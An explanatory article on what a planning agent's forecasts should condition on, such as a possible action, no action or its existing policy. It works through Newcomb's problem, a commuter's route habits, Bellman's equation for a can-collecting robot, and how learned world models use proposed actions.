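# Conditioning an agent's predictions on a possible action or on its existing policy

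## Agents, policies, world models and Newcomb's problem

An agent that plans ahead chooses by forecasting what will happen, and its forecast depends on what it assumes about its own behaviour. It may assume that it takes one particular action, assume nothing and allow for everything it might do, or assume that it keeps following its existing rule for choosing actions. In probability theory, conditioning on something means supposing it is true and adjusting every other probability to fit. What an agent should condition on is a question for both decision theory, the study of rational choice, and reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems that learn from rewards.

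It is almost obvious that a chess program should condition its predictions on each legal move in turn and compare the results. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what an agent should condition on when its world contains something that depends on how it decides, such as a copy of the agent or a person who has already predicted its choice.

### Agents, actions and policies

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings, acts on them and receives a payoff. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning gives the standard version in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where everything outside the agent is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and finds itself in a new situation. It aims to collect as much reward as it can over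 the long run.

One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. When the battery is high, the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. When it is low, the robot can also return to its base to recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can it collects. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

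An action is one thing done at one time, such as searching now. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". The robot has two options on a high battery and three on a low one, so it has six such rules to choose from, three of which include searching on a high battery. Seeing the robot search therefore doesn't show which policy it has, but anyone who knows its policy and the state of its battery knows what it will do. A policy can also give probabilities, so that on a low battery the robot searches one time in ten and otherwise recharges. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a still more general definition, in which a policy takes in the agent's whole history of actions and perceptions and returns a probability for each action. An agent's existing policy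 is the one it has when it makes a forecast, and a candidate policy is one it is considering adopting.

### World models, conditional probability and expected utility

A world model is an agent's probability distribution over the ways events could unfold. For example, a student who has not decided whether to study for an exam, but thinks it 60% likely that she will, might have the following model.

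| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Does not study | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The table covers her own behaviour as well as the exam result, whereas many world models in artificial intelligence leave out the agent's behaviour. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) argue in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* that one should first ask whether a model predicts observations from actions, actions from observations, or the two together as they actually unfold, and then ask which variables it predicts.

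The conditional probability of X given Y, written P(X | Y), is the probability that X and Y are both true divided by the probability that Y is true. For the student, the probability of passing is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9 given that she studies and 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.2 given that she does not. If Y has probability zero, P(X | Y) is undefined. This is rarely a problem for a student, but an agent that can predict itself may be certain that it will not take some action, and then it cannot use conditional probabilities to assess that action.

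Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by each outcome's probability if the agent performs the act. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the student's case with the same chances of passing. Passing after studying has a utility of 1, failing after studying −8, passing without studying 5, and failing without studying −2. The expected utility is 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1 for studying and 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6 for not studying, so she should study.

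The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry points out that studying raises the probability of passing. This makes dominance an unsafe guide to her choice. One option dominates another when it has the better outcome in every possible state of the world. Not studying dominates studying here, because it is better both if she is going to pass (5 against 1) and if she is going to fail (−2 against −8). But dominance is a safe guide only when the states do not depend on the act, and whether a case meets that condition can vary with the meaning of "depend".

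### The agent outside its world

In the usual picture, the agent and its environment are separate. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives situations and rewards in return. Sutton and Barto draw the boundary at the limit of the agent's control, so whatever the agent cannot change at will is part of the environment, even a robot's own motors and sensors. The agent may still know a lot about its environment, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it.

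The environment is then a function that gives the probability of each next situation s′ and reward r for every situation s and action a. Sutton and Barto write this probability as p(s′, r | s, a). The vertical bar comes from the notation for conditional probability, but they remark that here it is only a reminder that p specifies a distribution for each choice of s and a. The action is an input to the function, so it doesn't need a probability of its own.

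*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game that turns a sequence of button presses into a sequence of images on a screen. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself. To choose well, he works out the score each possible input would lead to and gives the best one. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like this "dualistic". Their formal example is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter that weighs up every environment a computer program could generate. No computer program could run AIXI itself, so the agent is of a different and more powerful kind than anything in the worlds it considers.

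The separation is accurate for programs that play chess or Go, where the position after a move doesn't depend on how the program chose it. It is also convenient, because if the environment is a function of the action, the agent can choose by finding the action with the highest expected payoff. The agent can then be uncertain only about which function the environment is.

### The agent inside its world

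Alexei's counterpart in *Embedded Agency* is Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Her action is a fact about that world, and she will take only one. She has no function that takes each possible action as input. Her world may also contain other agents running the same program on the same experiences, and it is unclear whether she should then reason as though her decision determined their actions as well as her own.

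Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put the idea into a small formal model. For a single decision it has three parts: the action a, the percept e that the agent receives afterwards and that fixes its payoff, and a hidden state s. The hidden state holds facts that the agent cannot see when it decides, and these can include facts about the agent itself. The world model is

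P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a).

The factors follow causal order. A hidden state influences which action the agent takes, and the state and action together influence what the agent then observes. The middle factor, P(a | s), distinguishes this model from the usual one, in which the agent is outside its world. Such an agent may also not know a hidden state that affects what it sees, but the state can influence its choice only through what it sees. Here the state can influence the choice in other ways, and the agent's model includes beliefs about its own actions. This part of a world model is called the self-model.

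An action can change the world, and it is also evidence about how the world already is. Everitt and colleagues give the example of looking at cat pictures online, which may be a way of procrastinating. It may also be a sign that the air in the room is bad, though closing the browser would not improve the air.

The more important cases involve agents that resemble one another. Meulemans and colleagues point out that several AI systems may derive from the same base model, much as related organisms share genes, and that unrelated agents may arrive at similar strategies because they face similar tasks. In both cases, one agent's actions are evidence about what the others will do. Meulemans and colleagues therefore design agents that form beliefs about a "universe", which consists of the environment and the agent's own policy, whereas a conventional agent forms beliefs only about the environment.

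The agent in the hidden-state model is only partly like Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent. It still has a fixed list of actions and percepts and a complete probability distribution over everything that matters. Emmy is smaller than her world and cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it, and there may be no clear boundary where her inputs and outputs begin. But the hidden-state model is enough to express the best-known puzzle about agents and predictions.

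### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now will alter the contents. The agent knows all of this and wants only to get as much money as possible.

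| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the content of the opaque box is part of the hidden state. It is linked to the agent's action by whatever the predictor based the forecast on. In Schwarz's version, the predictor is a demon who scanned the agent's brain the night before.

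The case for two-boxing is that it dominates. In each column of the table, the bottom row is $1,000 better, and the column is already settled. Schwarz imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave the agent richer. The friend will signal to take both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent can follow this advice without waiting for the signal or even having such a friend.

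One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, and most of those who took both left with a thousand. The million is very likely to be in the box given that the agent one-boxes, and very unlikely given that it two-boxes. Expected utility computed with these conditional probabilities, as in the student's case, is therefore higher for one-boxing. Since the agent's only aim is money, one-boxers find it strange to call the choice associated with getting rich irrational.

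Two-boxers answer that the comparison is unfair. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket would not make anyone rich. The one-boxers who left with a million had a full box in front of them and could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Causal decision theorists, who favour two-boxing, can accept that it would be rational to become disposed to one-box before the predictor makes the forecast, but they maintain that one-boxing is still a mistake once the forecast has been made.

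Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 who answered accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 31% gave another answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

Both sides accept the payoffs and the predictor's reliability. Each accuses the other of something like the student's error, using states that depend on the act, but they disagree about which kind of dependence matters. On the evidential reading, supposing an action means treating it as evidence, so supposing one-boxing makes a full box more probable. On the causal reading, it means imagining that the action is set from outside, which leaves the probability of a full box unchanged. The usual picture of an agent separate from its environment does not settle which reading is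 right. It assumes that each action comes with its own distribution over outcomes, and Everitt and colleagues observe that it is unclear what that distribution should be in Newcomb's problem.

The structure of Newcomb's problem is common and does not require a brain-scanning demon. A decision problem is Newcomblike if some fact that the action does not cause is correlated with the action or depends on the agent's policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest that people face such problems whenever an employer has judged how trustworthy they are or a parent has guessed their intentions, and that AI systems may face them in a purer form, since a predictor could read their source code. If the stakes are high enough, the predictor need not be much better than chance.

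## Three ways to ask a model for a forecast

Both sides of the argument over Newcomb's problem suppose an action and ask what would follow. An agent can also forecast without supposing any action, or by supposing the policy it already has. A single world model can produce all of these forecasts, and they can differ even in a simple case, such as a driver choosing between two routes to work.

### The driver's two habits

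Every morning the driver crosses a river by bridge or tunnel. She has one of two habits. With habit B she takes the bridge on 90% of days, and with habit T she takes it on 10% of days. Each habit is a policy that gives a probability to each action. She has never counted her trips and thinks the two habits are equally likely.

The road authority does keep count, and it opens an extra bridge lane to drivers it knows use the bridge regularly. If she has habit B, she can use the extra lane, and her chance of arriving on time by bridge is 0.7. If she has habit T, she has to queue in the ordinary lanes, and her chance by bridge is 0.5. Her chance through the tunnel is 0.62 with either habit.

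Her choice this morning doesn't affect whether she may use the lane, because the authority goes by her habit. As in Newcomb's problem, someone else has already responded to how she tends to choose. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw such problems as diagrams in which the decision and the rule behind it are separate points. In the driver's case, arrows would run from her habit to both her route and her access to the lane, but none would run from her route to her access. MacDermott and colleagues use their diagrams to compare decision theories, some of which suppose a particular decision and others a rule for deciding.

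Self-driving cars may face something similar. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical experiment in which a car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving presumably does better. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they rarely take risks, other drivers may cut them off more often. Careful driving is then slower than it was in the experiment and loses some of its safety benefit.

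### Supposing one action

Let h be the history, everything the agent has observed and done so far. Let a be an action it could take next, e an outcome and π a policy. The action-conditional forecast is P(e | h, a), the probability of the outcome given the history and the action. The agent computes it for each available action.

For the bridge, the driver first has to work out what she could infer about her habit from taking it. The probability that she has habit B and takes the bridge is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probability that she has habit T and takes the bridge is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. So if she takes the bridge, the probability that she has habit B is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9, and her forecast is

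P(on time | h, bridge) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68.

If she takes the tunnel, she probably has habit T, but her chance there is 0.62 with either habit. Based on these forecasts, she should therefore take the bridge. The forecasts use the evidential reading, which treats her route as evidence of her habit. The causal reading would leave the two habits equally likely and give a lower chance for the bridge.

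*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines an action-conditioned model as one that predicts the next observation from the history and the current action. The network in *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) predicts an action when given the history, the latest observation and the latest reward. If the input also includes an action, the network predicts the next observation. A planner can feed in several candidate actions and compare their predicted effects.

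### Supposing no action

The action-free forecast is P(e | h). It leaves the next action open and averages over whatever the agent may do:

P(e | h) = Σₐ P(a | h) × P(e | h, a).

The symbol Σₐ means "add up over all actions", and P(a | h) is the agent's probability that it will take action a. The driver is as likely to take the bridge as the tunnel, so her action-free forecast is 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.65. This forecast is useful to a colleague who must decide whether to start a meeting without her and can't influence her route.

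This forecast doesn't help the driver choose a route. The formula sums over all the actions, so it gives 0.65 whether she is considering the bridge or the tunnel. In general, if u(e) is the utility of outcome e, the expected utility Σₑ P(e | h) × u(e) doesn't contain a, so every action ties for best. A toll on the tunnel would break the tie, but she would then be choosing by the toll alone, and would take the bridge even if it were certain to make her late.

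She also can't work backwards from 0.65 to the forecasts she needs. It could be the average of 0.68 for the bridge and 0.62 for the tunnel, or of the reverse, in which case she should take the tunnel.

Zhu makes the same point about models that predict the next observation without the current action. These models average over the behaviour in their training data, which limits their use for planning. Their input may include past actions, but not the current one. Engineers train them anyway because video is plentiful, whereas records of actions and their results are expensive to collect. One remedy is to add the actions later. According to the survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), the video model V-JEPA 2 first learns to predict without actions, then adapts to robot data that includes actions so that it can plan towards a goal.

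The training data may record the behaviour of others instead of the agent's own. A model trained on footage of other commuters would average over their routes, regardless of which route the driver usually takes. To make an action-free forecast about herself, the driver needs a self-model that supplies P(a | h). A conventional planning agent has no self-model, so it cannot compute P(e | h) until it also has a policy.

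A model that covers actions and observations together can produce all of these forecasts. In *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) start from one probability distribution over a robot's future observations and actions. Averaging over the actions leaves what they call a passive world model, which makes action-free forecasts. Averaging over the observations leaves a policy. Conditioning on the actions gives a controllable world model, which makes action-conditional forecasts.

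Supposing no action is different from supposing that the agent does nothing, because doing nothing is an action, like the soda-can robot's option of waiting. Say the driver could also stay at home but almost never does. Her chance of arriving on time if she stays at home is 0, while her action-free forecast remains very close to 0.65. The 0 is an action-conditional forecast, so she can properly compare it with 0.68 and 0.62.

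Confusing a prediction conditioned on an agent's existing policy with one conditioned on a possible action can be dangerous. A lifeguard may predict that a struggling swimmer will survive because she expects to swim out and help. If she took this as a forecast of what happens when she does nothing, she would conclude that she could stay in her chair.

### Supposing the existing policy

The policy-conditional forecast is P(e | h, π), where π is the policy the agent already has. It averages over actions too, but it uses the probabilities that the policy gives them:

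P(e | h, π) = Σₐ π(a | h) × P(e | h, a, π).

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a after history h. If the driver has habit B, her chance of arriving on time is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.692. If she has habit T, it is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.608.

Only one of these figures describes her, and it cannot help her choose today's route because the sum again covers all the actions. If her habit is T, the bridge and the tunnel both get a score of 0.608.

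In the policy-conditional forecast, the driver takes her habit as given and is unsure only which route she will take today. In the action-free forecast, she is also unsure of her habit, so she forecasts 0.65, the average of the policy-conditional forecasts for the two habits, 0.692 and 0.608. Learning her habit would move her forecast to one of those figures, but it would not help her rank the routes.

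She could also get there gradually. If she remembers taking the bridge yesterday, the probability that she has habit B rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and her action-free forecast rises to 0.9 × 0.692 + 0.1 × 0.608, or about 0.684. With more memories like that, it would approach 0.692. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes an idealised agent that learns about itself in this way. The agent, Self-AIXI, is a variant of AIXI that assigns a probability to each policy it might have and updates these probabilities after each of its own actions. If an agent is certain of its policy, its action-free and policy-conditional forecasts are the same.

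### Supposing the policy and an action together

An agent can also estimate the probability of an outcome given both an action and its existing policy, P(e | h, a, π). For the driver, these probabilities are the ones given in the original description of her problem. The table lists them beside the other forecasts.

| Chance of arriving on time | Habit B | Habit T | Habit unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
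| Bridge | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Tunnel | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Route left open | 0.692 | 0.608 | 0.65 |

If the driver supposes that she has habit T, the tunnel is better, by 0.62 to 0.5. Under the action-conditional forecasts in the right-hand column, she would choose the bridge instead. Its figure of 0.68 is based on a 90% chance that a person who takes the bridge has habit B and can use the extra lane. Once she supposes she has habit T, taking the bridge is no longer evidence for B, and she must expect to queue.

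The tunnel row has the same figure throughout because the driver's habit has no further effect on the outcome once she is in the tunnel. Philosophers and statisticians then say that the action screens off the policy from the outcome. In the usual picture of an agent outside its environment, the bridge row would also have a single figure, because once the driver supposes an action, also supposing her policy doesn't change the forecast. The bottom row could still vary, since the probability that she takes the bridge differs between the two habits.

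A forecast conditioned on both an action and a policy is undefined as a conditional probability if the policy never takes that action. If habit T meant always using the tunnel, for example, the probability of having habit T and taking the bridge would be zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the agent's model to give every action some probability in every hidden state. In Bell and colleagues' decision problems, the action and the policy are separate inputs to the function that determines what happens next, and the function has a value for every pair, including those in which the policy never takes the action. A driver with such a model could still look up what would happen if someone who always used the tunnel took the bridge.

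Some machine-learning researchers condition on both an action and a policy for a different reason. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-conditioned Environment Models are More Generalizable*, use the example of a two-legged robot that can walk, run or jump. Their system infers from the movements so far which policy is producing them, and uses this to predict the next state. The robot obeys the same physics under every policy, but a model of limited size can be more accurate if it concentrates on the situations that a particular policy leads to. In simulations, this gave better estimates of how well a policy would perform. A large enough model wouldn't need to know the robot's policy, whereas even a perfect model would need to know the driver's, because her habit determines which lane she may use.

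### One action now and the policy afterwards

Most agents face further decisions after the current one, so a common way to evaluate an action is to assume that the agent takes it now and follows its existing policy afterward. In reinforcement learning, the expected total reward under this assumption is called the action's Q-value.

Suppose the driver has habit T, she counts on-time arrivals over two days, and one trip doesn't change the authority's view of her. If she takes the bridge today and then follows her habit, she can expect 0.5 + 0.608 = 1.108 on-time arrivals. If she takes the tunnel today and then follows her habit, she can expect 0.62 + 0.608 = 1.228. If she follows her habit on both days, she can expect 2 × 0.608 = 1.216.

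The last figure is the average of the other two, weighted by how often habit T takes each route: 0.1 × 1.108 + 0.9 × 1.228 = 1.216. An average is never higher than the highest number in it, so at least one action now must do at least as well as following the existing policy. Catt and colleagues' Self-AIXI chooses the action with the highest value of this kind. Since the agent is unsure of its own policy, each action's value is an average over the policies the agent might have.

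In Self-AIXI's world, the environment responds only to actions, so the existing policy matters only for what the agent does later. Bell and colleagues use a Q-value in which the environment can also respond directly to the policy. The driver's calculation uses this kind of Q-value, because her habit affects both tomorrow's choice and which lane she can use today.

### Supposing a candidate policy

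An agent considering a change of policy can forecast what would happen under a different one. The forecast P(e | h, π′) has the same form as the policy-conditional forecast, but π′ is a candidate policy, and the agent compares the results for several candidates. The driver's figures are 0.692 for habit B and 0.608 for habit T, so B is the better habit. These figures rank policies, so she can use them to choose today's route only by adopting a policy and following it.

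The figure for B assumes that the authority lets her use the extra lane. Suppose instead that she has had habit T for years and switches to B tomorrow, while the authority still lists her as a tunnel user. Her chance of arriving on time would then be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.512, lower than if she had kept habit T. To forecast the results of a new policy, she needs to know which parts of the world would respond to it, and how soon.

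In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a predictor responds to the agent's policy straight away. The experiment is a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque box if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing. The predictor reads this policy and has an accuracy α between 0.5, which is pure guessing, and 1, which is perfect. It forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected payoff of a candidate policy is $10 times this probability, plus $1 times the probability of two-boxing, which comes to

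11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p.

If α is above 0.55, the payoff rises with p, and the best policy is always to one-box. If α is below 0.55, the best policy is always to two-box. The agent in the experiment consistently found the best policy.

Everitt and colleagues give an exact definition for deterministic policies. They condition on the set of possible histories in which the agent does what π′ prescribes at every step from now until the end of its life. They give the agent a finite lifetime because the probability of matching a policy forever is typically zero.

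Under this definition, a policy is a pattern of behaviour, and the agent's future actions count as evidence about the present. Suppose the driver conditions on taking the bridge both today and tomorrow. The probability of both trips is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with habit B and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 with habit T, so she would be almost 99% likely to have habit B. Her chance of arriving on time today would be about 0.698, compared with 0.68 if she conditions only on today's trip. The estimate is higher because tomorrow's trip is further evidence that she has habit B, even though it has no effect on today's traffic.

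The following table lists the forms, with the driver's chance of arriving on time except where it gives a number of arrivals.

| Forecast | Supposition, besides the history h | Question | Driver's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-conditional | Action a | What is likely to happen if I take this action? | 0.68 by bridge, 0.62 by tunnel |
| Action-conditional, for doing nothing | The action of doing nothing | What is likely to happen if I do nothing? | 0 if she stays at home |
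| Action-free | None | What is likely to happen, allowing for everything I might do? | 0.65 |
| Policy-conditional | Existing policy π | What is likely to happen if I act as I usually do? | 0.692 with B, 0.608 with T |
| Action plus existing policy | Both a and π | What is likely to happen if I take this action, given the policy I have? | With T, 0.5 by bridge and 0.62 by tunnel |
| Action now, existing policy afterwards | Action a now, then π | What is likely to happen if I take this action and then go on as usual? | With T, 1.108 arrivals in two days if she starts by bridge, 1.228 if by tunnel |
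| Candidate policy | Another policy π′ | What is likely to happen if I have this policy instead? | 0.692 for B, 0.608 for T, if the lane follows the policy |

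## Why forecasts are usually made conditional on the action

Most planning programs use action-conditional forecasts. They predict the result of one possible action or sequence of actions, do the same for the alternatives, and pick the one with the best predicted result. The argument for planning this way has four premises:

1. To choose, an agent has to compare its options.
2. A forecast that supposes the agent's existing policy goes out of date when the agent changes that policy.
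3. If the world responds only to actions, action-conditional forecasts are enough to find the best policy.
4. One action-conditional model can assess many policies, whereas a model of what happens under one policy describes only that policy.

Each premise faces a practical objection, usually about what an agent can learn from limited experience.

### Comparing the options

A choice depends on how the options differ. Action-free and policy-conditional forecasts don't show those differences, since they give both of the driver's routes the same score.

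The objection is that an agent may have little experience of some of its options. Suppose a driver has used the tunnel 400 times and the bridge four times, and her true chances of arriving on time are 0.62 and 0.5. If she estimates these chances from her past trips, she will typically be off by about 0.02 for the tunnel and 0.25 for the bridge. The error for the bridge is about twice the 0.12 difference between the routes. Her forecast of how often she arrives on time overall is much more accurate, because it uses all 404 trips.

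Learned models have the same problem. The system in *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) learns the effects of actions from recorded demonstrations, which show only what the demonstrators did. Researchers use "coverage" to mean how much relevant information a dataset contains about the behaviour they want to assess.

But the driver can't use her general forecast, accurate as it is, to decide whether to change her route. If she doesn't know enough about the bridge, she can try it a few more times, draw on her experience of similar roads, or stick to the tunnel until she learns more. A commuter risks little by trying an unfamiliar action, but a robot near a staircase could fall, so designers sometimes restrict a planner to actions that the data cover well.

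### Changing the plan

Suppose the soda-can robot's existing policy is to search when its battery is high and wait when it is low. The battery is now low, and waiting neither drains nor charges it. If the robot conditions its forecast on this policy, it will forecast that its battery stays low forever. That forecast is correct as long as the robot keeps the policy, but it is also a good reason to abandon the policy. Once the robot decides to recharge, the forecast is wrong. The action-conditional forecast "if I recharge, my battery will be high" is correct both before and after the decision.

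The same difficulty arises in actor-critic reinforcement learning, where an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how well the actor's current policy will do. Each time the actor improves, the critic's estimates go out of date. Bai, Han and Xu (2025), in *Functional Critics Are Essential For Actor-critic*, call this the "moving target" problem. They address it with a critic that takes a description of the policy as an input, so it can assess both the new policy and the old one. Earlier critics of this type had struggled to compete with standard ones.

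Action-conditional forecasts can also go out of date if the agent learned them from someone else's choices. Suppose the robot has a log from a period when a human operator decided when it should search. Half of all days have a big meeting, after which a search finds 8 cans. On other days it finds 2. The operator knew the schedule and sent the robot to search on 90% of meeting days and 10% of other days, but the log doesn't mention meetings. On days when the robot searched, it found an average of

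0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 cans.

If the robot adopts a policy of searching every day, it will find an average of only 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 cans a day. The meetings influenced both the logged action and the number of cans, so searching looks more productive in the log than it is.

The robot could correct this by including the meeting schedule in its description of the situation. It could also search on randomly chosen days for a while, so that its choice is unrelated to the meetings. Learned world models often lack such safeguards. According to *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026), researchers usually justify giving their models an action as input by showing that the predictions or plans turn out well. They less often establish when the data are enough to isolate the action's effect. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) similarly observes that work in this area has mostly aimed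 at good prediction and control, and has not shown that the models recover the underlying causes.

### When the world responds only to actions

In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history or the policy that produced the action. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) draws such a world as a diagram in which the policy and the function that governs the next state are separate inputs. The best policy is then the one with the highest expected utility when the rest of the diagram stays the same.

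An agent in a Markov decision process can find the best policy from action-conditional forecasts alone. The standard method uses an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

V(s), the value of state s, is the total reward the agent can expect from that state if it always chooses the best action. The expected immediate reward for action a is r(s, a), and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The equation defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, for the action that makes this sum largest.

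The soda-can robot has two states, high and low battery. Suppose that searching finds 5 cans and that, on a high battery, it leaves the battery low half the time. On a low battery, searching has a 75% chance of running the battery flat. If that happens, someone rescues and recharges the robot, and it gets a reward of −3 instead of any cans. The expected reward for searching on a low battery is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1. Waiting brings in 1 can, and recharging brings in none. The discount factor γ is 0.5.

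| Battery | Action | Expected reward now | Chance that the battery is high next | Reward now plus discounted future value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | 5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| High | Wait | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Low | Search | −1 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Low | Wait | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Low | Recharge | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The robot can calculate the last column from the two before it. It gives both states a starting value of 0 and then applies the equation repeatedly. The value of a high battery goes from 0 to 5, 6.5, 7.25 and 7.625, and the value of a low battery goes from 0 to 1, 2.5, 3.25 and 3.625. After the first round, each round halves the distance to the final values, 8 and 4. In the first round, waiting seems best on a low battery because it brings in a can immediately. From the second round on, recharging is better because it leads to a state in which the robot can search safely.

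The equation contains no policy, so the robot doesn't need to know what it usually does to work out that it should search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low. If it had assumed that it would keep waiting whenever its battery was low, it would have valued that state at only 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

This works only if the table stays the same whatever policy the robot adopts. The driver has no such table, because the road authority responds to her habit, and that changes her chances when she takes the bridge.

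*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof includes a method for reconstructing the probabilities of the next state from the agent's policy. This method is more accurate for agents that perform better or can handle more complex goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, although the models reconstructed from them are less accurate.

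### How learned world models use a proposed action

An agent can give a learned world model a hypothetical action. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent therefore doesn't have to carry out the action to predict its result. The agent can also add the prediction to the history, propose another action and continue for as many steps as it likes.

Many recent models for robots predict a compressed description of the next camera image, called a latent state, instead of the image itself. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), one network compresses the image, another converts the action into a suitable input, and a predictor combines the two to give the next latent state. The predictor in *DWM* (2026) takes a short sequence of past latent states and actions, ending with the proposed action.

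*Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) describes a common way to plan with such a model. The user supplies an image of the goal, such as a block in the right place. The planner draws many candidate action sequences at random, uses the model to predict where each would end, and measures how far each predicted end state is from the goal. It keeps the best few sequences, draws new candidates that resemble them, and repeats. The robot usually carries out only the beginning of the best plan before it plans again.

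Other systems use their forecasts to train a policy in advance. *ActField* (2026) contrasts Dreamer, which learns a policy from imagined sequences of events, with TD-MPC, which searches for a good action sequence when it has to act. Both need a model that can predict the results of actions the agent hasn't taken.

The action can also be text. Code World Model and Qwen-AgentWorld (June 2026) predict what a computer terminal will display after a command. An AI agent can use such a prediction to check a command before running it.

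A model can take the action as an input and still make little use of it. Successive camera images are usually very similar, so a model can predict well on average while missing the small changes that depend on the action. To address this, *AD-WM* (2026) trains the model so that the action can be inferred from the change it predicts. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) penalises a model during training if its predictions remain accurate when it receives the wrong actions.

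### Planning with an inaccurate model

Solving the Bellman equation gives the best policy if the forecasts are correct. But when the model is learned, a planner that looks for the highest predicted value tends to choose plans that the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, even though the plan it belongs to is worth 0. A forecast for the existing policy doesn't have this bias, because the agent didn't select that forecast for being high.

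A single error can also be serious. Imgrund and colleagues give the example of a script meant to delete old files from a project folder. The world model assumes that the computer has a setting for the folder's location. On the real machine the setting is missing, and the script deletes system programs instead.

A planner chooses according to how the model ranks its options, so a model with good average accuracy can still lead to bad plans. In *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, An, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved a bound on how much each plan's predicted cost can change when blur or some other disturbance alters the camera image. If the best plan has a cost of 10, its nearest rival has a cost of 14, and neither can change by more than 1.5, the planner's choice will stay the same. If each can change by 2.5, the choice may change. Even when the choice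 is guaranteed to stay the same, it could be a bad one if the model was wrong about the undisturbed image.

Planning again after every few steps limits the damage from prediction errors, because each new observation corrects the model's estimate of the agent's situation. Designers can also make the planner predict fewer steps ahead or penalise plans whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) avoid planning. They use action-conditional prediction only to train the agent's internal representation of its situation, and the agent then learns from its rewards which actions are good.

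### One model for many policies

The robot's table has five rows, one for each action in each state. These rows are enough to forecast what will happen under any of the robot's six deterministic policies, and under any policy that chooses partly at random. To forecast the next state under a policy, the agent averages the forecasts in the rows for its current state, weighted by how often the policy takes each action.

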